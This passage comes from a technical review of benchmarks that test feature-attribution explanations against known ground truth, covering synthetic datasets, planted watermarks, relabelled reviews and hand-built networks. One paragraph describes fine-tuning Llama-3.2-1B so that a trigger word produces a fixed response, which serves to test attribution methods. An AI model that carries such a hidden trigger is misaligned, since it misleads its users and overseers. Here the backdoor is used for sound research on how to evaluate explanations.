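Yasenov and Adams-Cohen leave undefined scores out and report how many there were. Rank correlation is undefined when all the estimated importances are equal, as happens if a model finds no useful variables. For the elastic net, it was undefined in 288 of the 600 runs where the outcome depended only on products of variables and importance meant a variable's additional predictive value. An average over the other 312 runs probably leaves out many of the worst failures.

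Evaluators sometimes exclude instances on purpose. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic tables with 20 features, scores explanations only for cases the model classified correctly. That leaves about 921 of 1,000 test cases for its linear dataset but about 840 for one in which features interact. The restriction is reasonable when the reference comes from the rule that generated the data, since a wrong prediction suggests the model may not have followed the rule. But the scores then exclude explanations of the model's mistakes, which are often the predictions people most want explained.

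An average can also hide large differences between instances. In Rahnama and colleagues' results for the Adult dataset, LIME's mean rank correlation was −0.086, but the accuracy of its explanations for individual instances ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

### What a score report should contain

A reader needs the following to interpret a recovery score:

- The number of features per instance, the size of the gold sets, and K, including whether the evaluator used the gold set to choose it.
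- Recall and precision, each with its chance level. Where instances differ in length, the evaluator should compute the chance level for each one before averaging.
- If the reference includes numerical scores, at least one measure of order and one of relative size, with the treatment of signs, ties and unimportant features.
- The weight given to each instance, and the number of instances excluded or left without a defined score.
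- The spread across instances, and an error margin that states which variation it covers. *AGOP-IxG* reports variation over four random seeds, each with a new dataset and a new model. The error bars in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's charts instead show how much results differ between simulation settings, so they don't show how precisely the study measured the result in any one setting.

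## How are important features made known in synthetic data, and does a trained model learn them?

Taking the gold set from a readable model limits the test to models that people can already read. To test explanations of neural networks, evaluators often generate the data themselves:

1. Choose a labelling rule that reads only some of the inputs. With ten features, the label might depend on the first two alone.
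2. Draw random values for all ten features and label each case by the rule.
3. Train a model on these cases and check its accuracy.
4. Run the explanation method on the trained model.
5. Compare the features it selects with the features that the rule reads.

The features that the rule reads are the data-level reference, and the evaluator has to assume that the model learned to use them.

### Four standard datasets

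Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, built four datasets in this way, which later researchers have adapted. Each case has ten features, X₁ to X₁₀, which follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, except in the switch dataset. The paper gives the probability of label 1 as proportional to e^s, where s is a score. On the usual reading, this means P(Y = 1) = e^s / (1 + e^s), so label 1 is the more likely one whenever s is positive. The scores are:

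- **XOR:** s = X₁X₂
- **Orange skin:** s = X₁² + X₂² + X₃² + X₄² − 4
- **Nonlinear additive:** s = −100 sin(2X₁) + 2|X₂| + X₃ + exp(−X₄)
- **Switch:** X₁ comes from one of two normal distributions, centred at 3 and −3, with equal probability. If it comes from the one centred at 3, features 2 to 5 determine the label by the orange skin formula. Otherwise, features 6 to 9 determine it by the nonlinear additive formula.

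The XOR dataset tests whether a method can find features that matter only in combination. Label 1 is more likely when X₁ and X₂ have the same sign, but neither feature alone helps predict the label. In the orange skin dataset, most cases with label 1 lie outside a sphere around the origin. In the switch dataset, each case has five important features, X₁ and the four in the formula that applies to that case, so the correct set of features differs from case to case.

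The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the switch dataset. A later passage assigns features 2 to 5 to the distribution centred at −3. If an evaluator generated the data from one description and scored it by the other, a perfect explanation would get a recall of 0.2, because X₁ is the only feature in both gold sets.

Akhavan Rahnama criticizes the first three datasets because their gold set is the same for every case. In the orange skin dataset, for example, X₁ is a gold feature even when it equals zero, where it adds nothing to the score and the gradient of the score with respect to it is zero. Akhavan Rahnama also objects that the two distributions in the switch dataset overlap around zero, where features 2 to 9 could all count as important. This second problem is minor, because if both distributions have variance 1, only about one value of X₁ in 740 falls on the wrong side of zero.

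Chen and colleagues trained a neural network with three hidden layers on each dataset. They judged from its error rate that it was safe to assume the network used the gold features and ignored the others. They then compared six explanation methods: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, DeepLIFT (which traces a change in the output back through the network's layers) and their own method, L2X.

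A method's score for each case was the median rank of the gold features when all ten features were ranked by attribution. With four gold features, the best possible score is 2.5, which means they ranked first to fourth. L2X did best on the nonlinear additive and switch datasets. On XOR it tied for first with DeepLIFT and SHAP, and on orange skin every method came close to the best possible score.

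The median rank can be perfect even when a method misses an important feature. Suppose that in the switch dataset a method ranks the four features in the formula first to fourth and puts X₁ last. The gold features then have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with a median of 3, the same as in a perfect ranking. Recall among the top five would be 0.8 rather than 1.

### How selection methods lose the switch

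L2X is an instance-wise selection method: it learns to pick a subset of features for each case. It trains two networks together. The selector takes all the features and picks k of them, and the predictor is trained to reproduce the output of the model being explained from only those k. Once trained, the selector can explain a new case in a single pass, while LIME and SHAP must run the model many times.

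Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a flaw in this design. In a switch dataset, the selector can use the switching feature to choose the features for the formula that applies, then leave the switching feature out. The predictor can still infer the formula from which features it receives. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the method also penalizes the number of selected features, its best solution leaves out the switching feature, even though that feature affects every case.

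They tested this on three datasets with 11 features. The sign of X₁₁ decides which of two formulas produces the label, and the formulas are versions of XOR, orange skin and the nonlinear additive rule, two per dataset. The methods learned from the generated labels, with no separate model to explain. INVASE is another method that trains its selector and predictor together. REAL-X, the authors' own method, trains the predictor on random subsets of features, so the predictor can't learn to read anything into the selector's choices. BASE-X serves as a control, because it uses the same optimization procedure as REAL-X but trains the two networks together. The table gives the range over the three datasets, in per cent:

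| Method | Switching feature selected | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3–61.5 | 78.5–81.1 | 78.0–81.0 |
| INVASE | 37.6–47.2 | 80.4–86.3 | 96.9–98.9 |
| BASE-X | 24.5–35.0 | 75.6–84.7 | 98.4–98.9 |
| REAL-X | 100 | 93.5–98.4 | 89.3–97.4 |

Even when recall is 80% or more, much of what is missed is the switching feature. In the dataset that combines orange skin with the additive rule, every case has five gold features, so missing one lowers recall for that case by 20 points. INVASE missed the switching feature in 62.4% of cases, which accounts for about 12.5 of the 13.7 points by which its average recall fell short of 100%. REAL-X always found the switching feature but selected more irrelevant features than INVASE did.

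On the same dataset, INVASE's predictor was right in 80.6% of cases and REAL-X's in 79.6%, so someone choosing between them by accuracy would have picked INVASE, even though it usually missed the switching feature.

The flaw can be much worse on real images. L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy when the predictor received a single pixel. The selector had already identified the digit, and its choice of pixel encoded the digit for the predictor. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same selections to a predictor trained on random subsets of pixels, accuracy fell to 11.4%, close to chance for ten digits.

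### Gaussian clusters

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) designed a dataset meant to guarantee that an accurate model learns the intended features. They were concerned that correlated features could stand in for the intended ones, as "wonderful" did for "superb" in the earlier example.

Their generator places K cluster centres far apart and draws points around each one from a normal (Gaussian) distribution in which the features are independent. Each cluster k has a mask m_k, a row of zeros and ones, and a row of weights w_k between −1 and 1. The label of a point x in cluster k is a function, such as the logistic, of

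s = Σ_j m_kj w_kj x_j

so a feature affects the labels in a cluster only if the mask has a one for it. Those features are the gold set for every point in the cluster. By default there are 20 features and ten clusters, and each feature has a 25% chance of a one, which gives five gold features per cluster on average.

Agarwal and colleagues offer a theorem that assumes the features are independent, distances between clusters are much larger than distances within them, and each cluster has a single correct ranking of its important features. Under these conditions, they claim, the most accurate model must follow that ranking in every cluster. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model ranked the features differently in some cluster, one could build a more accurate model that ranked them correctly.

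The theorem is about the most accurate model, but the paper's main text extends it to "any accurate model", which the theorem doesn't establish. A feature with a small weight has little effect on accuracy. If a cluster is centred on zero for two gold features with weights 0.9 and 0.05, ignoring the second changes which label is more likely for fewer than 2% of points, so a model could ignore it and still be very accurate.

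The default settings also don't fully meet the conditions. The features are independent within each cluster but not across the whole dataset, because each of the ten centres has the value 6 on its own feature and 0 on all the others. A point with a value near 6 on the first feature therefore almost certainly has a value near 0 on the second. Two points in different clusters are typically about 10.6 apart, which is not "much larger" than the 6.3 typical of two points in the same cluster. The clusters are still easy to tell apart because they barely overlap.

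Agarwal and colleagues don't use the benchmark's masks to score explanations of neural networks. They report scores against known answers only for logistic regression, where they can use the model's own weights as the reference. A logistic regression couldn't learn ten different masks, since it applies the same weights to every point.

### Shapes on cluttered backgrounds

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for images. Each image contains a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, and the network must classify it as one of these six kinds. The shapes vary randomly in colour, size, rotation and position, and appear on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The reference is the region that the shape occupies.

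The design is meant to stop networks from relying on the background. The backgrounds have the same distribution for all six classes, so they don't help predict the class, and the test images use different backgrounds from the training images. The study's four networks reached about 99% accuracy on the test images. Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that the networks must be using the shapes, and that attribution to the background is therefore an error.

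They ran ten explanation methods on these networks and scored each map by its cosine similarity to the reference. Their main aim was to find out which measures of explanation quality to trust on real photographs, where no reference exists, so they checked how closely each measure followed the cosine scores. Average Drop, a common measure of how much the network's confidence falls when the image keeps only what the map highlights, followed them least closely. This is not surprising, because highlighting the whole image gives a perfect Average Drop. Their own measure, ARCC, which rewards compact maps and checks the effect of altering pixels in order of importance, followed them most closely.

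The networks' accuracy shows that they use the shapes, because guessing from the background would be right only one time in six, but it doesn't show that they use the whole of each shape. *AttributionLab* points out that, in data of this kind, a network can recognize a square by its full area, its straight sides or just its corners. Suppose a filled square covers 400 pixels and a network uses only 100 of them, near the corners. A map that highlights exactly those 100 pixels is correct, but its cosine similarity to a reference that marks the whole square is 100 / (√100 × √400) = 0.5. A map that highlights all 400 pixels scores 1.

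To tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network has to use the pixels inside the outline, which are background in the empty circle. A reference that includes only the outline of an empty shape therefore leaves out pixels that the network needs.

### The blame problem

The square is an example of the blame problem. The correct map scores badly because the network learned to use only part of what the reference marks as important.

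The problem can also make the test rank a worse method above a better one. Suppose the rule uses features A and B, but the model uses only A. Scored against the rule, an explanation that correctly names only A has a recall of 0.5, while one that wrongly adds B has perfect recall and precision.

*AttributionLab* shows that a network can learn in this one-sided way. The training data consisted of two images, one for each class. The first showed a large rectangle in the centre and a small one near the top left edge. The second showed a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. By design, both objects in each image counted as important, and the trained network classified both images correctly.

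They then split each image in two, one with only the central object and one with only the object near the edge. The network was right on both images with edge objects but on only one of the two with central objects, which is no better than guessing. They concluded that it relied only on the edge objects.

This is good evidence that the network didn't need the central objects, but two images can't show that it ignored them completely, since a network that used them weakly could get the same result. Removing an object also produces an image unlike anything in the training data. And with one image per class, either object is enough to identify the class, so the network didn't have to learn both. The demonstration shows that a network can reach full training accuracy while ignoring a designed feature, but not how often this happens with thousands of varied images.

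High accuracy on a dataset also does not always determine how a model treats inputs outside it, and many explanation methods use such inputs. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues generated 54 loan applications from an equation with three inputs (job condition, credit score and debt ratio), each taking one of four whole-number values. Their networks classified all 54 correctly, with no cases held back for testing.

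One study compared LIME's coefficients with reference coefficients from the same kind of regression, fitted to the generated data. LIME put the three features in the same order as the reference in only 17.9% of cases. Random ordering would match about 16.7% of the time, since three features have six possible orders.

LIME may be at fault for this. It runs the network on altered copies of an application, which can have values such as 1.4 that never occur in the data, and Amiri and colleagues think its main disadvantage was not knowing which values were allowed. But the training data don't determine how the network should respond between whole numbers, so LIME may have described the network correctly while the reference described the equation.

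In data made of Gaussian clusters, the features marked as important can also differ from those a trained model uses. Akhavan Rahnama trained a neural network on a version with two features and four clusters and plotted its decision boundary. In one cluster, the mask gives the horizontal feature no importance, but the nearest part of the boundary separates the classes along that feature. An explanation that names the horizontal feature would be marked wrong, although the network uses it.

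The dataset's design suggests why this happens. To apply the right weights to a point, a model first has to identify the point's cluster. With the default settings, the clearest sign of the third cluster is a value near 6 on the third feature, but the mask has a 75% chance of leaving this feature out of the cluster's gold set. In the other datasets, the switching feature plays the same role and is counted as important.

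Agarwal and colleagues could reply that their reference is local. Small changes to the third feature don't move a point into another cluster, so they needn't affect the output. This is a fair defence for gradients. But replacing the feature with its dataset average would change its value from about 6 to 0.6, and the model might then apply different weights. A method that removes features this way could give the third feature a high attribution and be right about the model.

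### When an accurate model must use the features

Chen and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues, and Domeniconi and colleagues all reply to the blame problem by saying that a sufficiently accurate model must have learned the designed features. Whether this is true depends on how accurate a model could be without each feature. If no model can exceed 80% accuracy on new cases without feature j, a model that reaches 85% must be using it.

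XOR meets this condition easily. A model that lacks either X₁ or X₂ can't do better than 50% accuracy, and a model with both can reach at most about 63%, because the labels are partly random. So a network with 60% accuracy on a large set of new cases must be using both features, even though a 40% error rate looks poor.

In the nonlinear additive dataset, the term −100 sin(2X₁) is much larger than the others. At X₁ = 0.5, it is about −84, while the other three terms add up to 4 if X₂ = 1, X₃ = 1 and X₄ = 0. A model that reads only X₁ can exceed 99% accuracy, and the other three features add less than half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues assume that a low error rate shows that the network uses the gold features, but that assumption is unsafe here. A correct explanation of a network that used only X₁ would give every other feature a score of zero. If the scorer broke these ties at random,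 recall among the top four would average 0.5.

Jethani and colleagues give a milder version of the formula, with the features renumbered:

s = −10 sin(0.2X₇) + |X₈| + X₉ + exp(−X₁₀) − 2.4

Here the first term typically varies by about 2 in either direction, about as much as exp(−X₁₀) does, so a model that used only one feature would lose far more accuracy. The coefficients can therefore determine whether high accuracy is good evidence that a model uses every gold feature.

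A model can also be accurate without using an important feature if another feature is closely correlated with it. Suppose the label is 1 whenever feature A is positive, and another feature, C, has a correlation of 0.99 with A. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, a model that uses only C will be right about 95.5% of the time. So 95% accuracy doesn't show that the model uses A, but 98% does if no feature other than C carries information about A. Such redundancy is hard to avoid in images because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, and one part of an object is often enough to identify it.

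The accuracy also has to be measured on enough new cases. A model can memorize a small training set by using any feature that happens to distinguish the examples, as the network trained on two images probably did. With a small test set, chance can lift the measured accuracy above the threshold.

A model that passes this test for every gold feature may still use other features. A network can respond slightly to an irrelevant feature and lose almost no accuracy, and an explanation that reports this response is correct. The most accurate model may even need a feature that the labelling rule doesn't use, if that feature is a suppressor variable that cancels noise in another. Evaluators can therefore use high accuracy to show that a gold feature belongs in the explanation, but not that all other features should be left out. To show that too, they need more control over the model, for example by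 setting its weights by hand.

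## How can evaluators make sure that the model uses the known features?

A model's accuracy proves that it uses a feature only if no model could be that accurate without the feature. Evaluators can create this condition by planting a feature in real data and making the rest of the input nearly useless for prediction. They can also avoid relying on accuracy alone by setting the model's weights themselves, or by measuring how a trained model's output changes when they remove parts of its input.

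### Planting a feature in real data

Zhou and colleagues imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from the X-rays of a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. The cancer centre stamps the time on its images and sees more cancer, so the network may learn to use the timestamp. It may also learn to use the medical signs, and high accuracy doesn't show which. Their remedy is to weaken the original signs until they can't explain the accuracy:

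1. Keep each image's label with probability r, and flip it otherwise.
2. Add a mark, such as a watermark, according to the new labels. For example, mark every positive image.
3. Train a network on the altered data and check its accuracy on new images.
4. Measure how much attribution an explanation method gives to the marked area.

Step 1 is called label reassignment. The original image gives no information about the new label beyond what the old label gives, and the two labels agree with probability r. Without the watermark, the best strategy is to predict the old label if r is above one half and the opposite label if it is below, which gives an accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.6, a network that reaches 85% accuracy must be using the watermark. With r = 0.5, a network without the watermark could only guess.

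Zhou and colleagues use the binomial distribution to calculate the chance that a network exceeds this limit by luck. On 200 test images with r = 0.5, a network that ignored the mark would have about a 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of getting at least 190 (95%) right. With r = 0.9, the chance is 0.8%, so 95% accuracy is much weaker evidence that the network uses the mark.

The evaluator also has to decide which pixels count as the planted feature. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A network can classify every image by checking only the top edge and predicting "negative" when it finds no watermark there. A correct explanation of a negative prediction would highlight the empty top edge. An evaluator who counted only the bottom edge as the planted feature would wrongly reject this explanation.

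Zhou and colleagues therefore use the joint effective region, which contains every pixel that any possible change could affect, whether or not the given image was changed there. Their score is the share of total absolute attribution that falls inside this region. A correct map scores high even if the network uses only part of the region, because its attribution still falls inside.

### Marked birds

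For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several easily confused bird species. They used five kinds of mark: blurring around the edges, dimming in the centre, a shift of colour in a stripe, random noise in a stripe, and a watermark. They then trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species with a random kind of mark. The labels were completely random (r = 0.5), and they added the mark only to the positive images.

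Seventy percent of these networks exceeded 95% accuracy on the test images, which they could do only by using the marks. Zhou and colleagues ran five explanation methods on them: the gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image; GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer; LIME; and a gradient-based version of SHAP. They expected close to 100% of the attribution to fall inside the joint effective region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution on average in a region that covered 40% of the image. A random map would place 40% there, so SHAP's result was a little less than halfway from chance to a perfect score.

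Expecting 100% is reasonable for a watermark but less clearly so for some of the other marks. A network that detects dimming in the centre might compare the centre with its surroundings, since some photographs are dark all over. The surroundings alone don't predict a random label, but they could help the network interpret the centre, as a suppressor variable does. A correct explanation would then give the surroundings some attribution.

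The maps often located a watermark better than they located its absence. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create one that is missing. Explanations of negative predictions may therefore mislead people even when explanations of positive ones are good.

They also varied the strength of the mark while keeping the region the same, for example by printing the watermark in type from 7 to 15 pixels high. SHAP detected watermarks better when they were more visible, which is a serious weakness in practice because people most need help with artefacts they can't easily see. The other combinations of method and mark showed no consistent trend. As a network became more accurate during training, attribution to the mark rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks.

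A further 120 networks tested what happens when the original image is still useful. Zhou and colleagues raised r from 0.5 to 1 and used Shapley values to divide the network's accuracy between the marked region and the rest of the image. For a nearly perfect network, the marked region's share should be at least

1.5 − r

which is 100% at r = 0.5, 70% at r = 0.8 and 50% at r = 1. With watermarks, SHAP's attribution to the region fell as r rose, as expected. The gradient followed the predicted range only on images with the watermark, and the other marks produced no such trend for any method. This is weaker evidence against the methods than the result at r = 0.5. The formula divides accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas SHAP divides the output for one image, so the two needn't match.

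### Planted words

The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only these articles could predict the label. Their network, which weighs the words of a review by attention, reached more than 97% accuracy. But only 8.6% of the attention fell on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

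In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review depended on the label and those in the other half were random. Zhou and colleagues trained 11 networks with the informative articles in the first half and 11 with them in the second. When the informative articles came first, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, but this varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. When they came second, they received 12.0%, about as much as the uninformative articles.

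The network's design may partly explain how it can be accurate while giving little attention to articles. It combines each word with its context before it computes attention, so when it attends to "beer", it could also be using information from the "the" in front of it. A user who reads the attention weights as a list of important words would still be misled.

Rationale models, in which a selector picks words and a classifier sees only those words, did better. When all the articles were informative, nearly all of these models had almost perfect precision and recall. The exception tended to pick the first few words of each review. When half of the articles were random, the models still selected almost only articles, but they missed some informative ones and included some random ones. This problem was worse for a model trained by reinforcement learning than for one trained with a smooth approximation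 of the selection step.

### Why a strong correlation isn't enough

Earlier tests planted features but left the other features in the data predictive. According to Zhou and colleagues, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly matched their class. The trained network was accurate on the backgrounds alone, so the paper concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone. The network could use either one, so the claim that only the background mattered was wrong.

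If a network correctly identifies animals in images without backgrounds, it must have learned something about the animals. Failure is harder to interpret, because such images are unlike the training data and the network may fail just because they are unfamiliar.

Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019). In that test, networks classify the background, but a foreground object is also correlated with the label and is supposed to receive high attribution. Because the background alone identifies the class, a network could ignore the object. Both tests also treat the background as separate from the object cut out of it, although a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows that there was a dog.

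### Changing only the labels

In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) leave the inputs unchanged and relabel only a selected group of reviews. They pick two words at random, find all the training reviews that contain both, and give all of them the label that was less common in that group. For example, if the words are "cotton" and "candy" and most reviews containing both are negative, they label all of those reviews positive, including "This cotton candy ruined my day".

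A model trained on this data should learn the exception. Sippy and colleagues required it to agree with the new rule on at least 90% of the selected reviews, and the average was 95%. A model that predicted the original labels would have agreed on at most half. They then explained predictions for test reviews whose labels the rule had reversed, and measured recall of the two words among the top one to five features. They repeated this with five random choices for each of five types of model on three datasets: film reviews from IMDb, phone reviews from Amazon and book reviews from Goodreads.

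Greedy removal was the best method, or among the best, in most tests on models that people can't read. It did worse than LIME and SHAP on decision trees, as in the 2016 experiment. The methods did not differ significantly on logistic regression.

The rule applies only if both words are present, so deleting either one from the full review should reverse the prediction. This would explain why greedy succeeded, which surprised Sippy and colleagues because greedy doesn't consider how words interact. Its success is therefore good evidence about rules that join words by "and" but weak evidence about rules that join them by "or", like the earlier toy classifier's.

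Data Staining gives a weaker guarantee than label reassignment. If "cotton" almost always appears with "candy", a model can follow the rule using "candy" alone, and an explanation that correctly names only "candy" receives only half the score. Sippy and colleagues argue that averaging over many random pairs of words makes this penalty affect all methods equally, so the scores can still rank them. This seems plausible if all the methods make similar mistakes. But a method that tends to list words correlated with the ones the model uses could gain an advantage, because it would sometimes name the expected word by accident.

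Planted features can test explanations of large networks with ordinary architectures and largely natural inputs, but nobody needs the resulting models. A network trained with r = 0.5 has learned to find a watermark, and learning about birds would not improve its predictions. Real artefacts may also be much harder to describe than a stripe or a pair of words. Zhou and colleagues recommend using such networks for a dry run, in which developers check that their chosen method finds features a network is certain to use before applying it to the model they care about.

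### Classifiers made from rules

An evaluator who writes the model doesn't have to infer what it learned. In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2021) generates transparent synthetic classifiers, so the reason for each decision is known by design. Guidotti objects that the usual tests check only whether an explanation leads to the same decision as the model. Two explanations can do that equally well while giving different reasons.

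Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, describe these classifiers as rule-based systems that take the place of a trained model. The method therefore has to explain the same classifier that supplies the right answer. They add that the approach suits only methods that work from inputs and outputs, such as LIME. It doesn't suit methods that use gradients or internal activations, because those methods need a network.

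### Networks with weights set by hand

*AttributionLab* provides such networks. The main one looks at an image containing four patches of different colours and identifies the colour with the most pixels. It does this with ReLU units, standard components that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a whole number x, the expression

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

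is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 if it isn't. Subtracting I_{>N}(x) from I_{>N−1}(x) gives a detector that responds only when x equals N. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers (its red, green and blue values), so three such detectors can recognize a colour. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the colour with the highest count wins.

The reference assigns +1 to every pixel of the winning colour, −1 to every pixel of the other three colours and 0 to the background. *AttributionLab* computes precision and recall with the sizes of the attributions instead of a top-K list, and a method passes if its F1 is at least 0.5. The results depended heavily on how the methods were set up:

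- DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by passing differences back through the network's layers, passed when signs didn't count. It failed when they did, because it often gave positive pixels negative scores and negative pixels positive ones.
- LIME treats each segment of an image as one feature, and its result depended on the program that drew the segments. It failed with one (Felzenszwalb), passed with another (Quickshift), and still passed at a stricter threshold of 0.6 with a third (SAM).
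- Integrated gradients and occlusion, a form of removal that covers one small area at a time, passed when they used the true background colour as their baseline. They failed with black, although the background was a very dark grey that looks almost the same.

The designed network makes it possible to explain the last result. Besides counting colours, it has extra channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and affect the count through random connections. These channels imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on inputs unlike their training data. Black is an unfamiliar colour here, so replacing a pixel with black removes the original colour but also activates the extra channels.

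The same effect undermines evaluations that alter pixels and measure how the output changes. *AttributionLab* ranked eight explanation methods by their F1 against the known answer, then by three such evaluations. With the extra channels, the reported rank correlations between these evaluations and F1 were 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65, and they rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81 when the channels were removed. The correlations with the channels may be even lower, because the rankings printed in the paper's appendix give −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02.

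Knowing every weight is still not enough to determine the right scores. The network turns its pixel counts into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each count and divides each result by their sum. Suppose three of the colours have 500, 490 and 470 pixels. Removing one pixel of the second colour changes the winner's probability about e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times as much as removing one pixel of the third, but the reference gives both pixels a score of −1. An explanation of the winner's probability that gave the third colour's pixels scores near zero would describe the network accurately but lose recall.

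### Unit tests for explanations

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, build small networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour, as programmers write separate tests for each function of a program. Their hand-built networks all take tables as input. One simply computes a weighted sum. In another, one feature can cancel the effect of a second, as when a normal temperature stops being reassuring because the patient has taken a drug that lowers fever. In a third, a value of zero is meaningful, as a heart rate of zero would be. Lee and colleagues obtained the reference scores by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. The table shows the mean squared error of seven methods on five of the hand-built networks, so lower is better:

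| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zero | Logical "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
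| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| LIME (Lasso) | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.058 |

Every method does well on the weighted sum, which is a reason not to rely on linear base models alone. Input × gradient fails on the meaningful zero because multiplying the gradient by a zero input always gives zero. KernelSHAP (the regression form of SHAP) and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, but on the cancellation network the error is 0.470 for KernelSHAP and 0.055 for Shapley sampling. The gap probably comes from how they sample and approximate those values.

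Exact answers can also expose programming errors. One network has features that add the same amount to the score of every class and so can't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should assign them no importance, but the version in Captum, a widely used software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalization step that Captum applied to the probabilities instead of the class scores. Applying the step to the class scores reduced the error to zero.

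Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. Explanations of the trained networks usually had larger errors, as expected when a network learns the rule imperfectly. The exception was cancellation, where integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but 0.060 on the trained one. In the hand-built network, cancellation switches off a single unit, which makes the gradient zero for both features. They suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so some gradient remains. A method can therefore fail on a hand-built network because the network is constructed in a way that training would rarely produce.

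Their tests on images and text use trained models, so it is somewhat less certain that the models use the known features. For text, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They then measured how much of the attribution fell on the trigger. Deleting one feature at a time scored 0.078 on one version of the model and a perfect 1.000 on another trained to respond more reliably. Integrated gradients scored −0.006 and 0.040 on the same two versions. The five methods tested ranked in the same order on both versions, so the ranking was more stable than the scores.

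Hand-built networks are the least realistic option. *AttributionLab* covers only image tasks and simple architectures, and its networks count coloured pixels. If an explanation method fails on such a network, evaluators know that the method can be wrong, because they know exactly how the network works. Passing is weaker evidence, since trained networks may cause problems that nobody has thought to build into the hand-built ones.

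### Removing parts from a trained model's input

A third approach is to train the model without restricting which features it uses, then measure which ones affect its output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) did this with *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings, feet and tails. The combination of parts determines which of 50 classes a bird belongs to. They measured a part's importance by how much the network's output changed when that part was removed.

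Removal methods use the same formula, but here the evaluator has the advantage of knowing exactly where each part is, because the images are artificial, and can replace it with the background behind it. The training data also includes birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the network was trained on. The reference describes the network even if the network misclassifies many birds, which removes the blame problem.

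Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable classes. They then turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from each point to the centre. For tables, they used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label was 1 when

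0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

and the importance of a feature was the change in the network's output when its value fell by one step. The trained models had F1 scores of 0.89 for classifying silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables.

No single kind of data tests all nine explanation methods. In the table, "similarity" is the total overlap between the explanation and the reference after each is scaled to sum to 1, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a method separates important points from randomly chosen ones, and 0.5 is chance.

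| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Time series, similarity | Time series, AUC | Tables, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
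| T-SHAP, regions | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 |

RISE hides random areas of the input and averages the results. T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series, and its two variants count as separate methods here. LORE explains a prediction with a rule it learns from artificial cases nearby.

On silhouettes, LIME has the lowest similarity and the highest AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background, but then fail to identify which parts of the bird mattered. Integrated gradients has a mean similarity of 0.380 and a standard deviation of 0.430, which is close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean. Most individual scores must therefore be near 0 or near 1, with few images scoring close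 to the mean.

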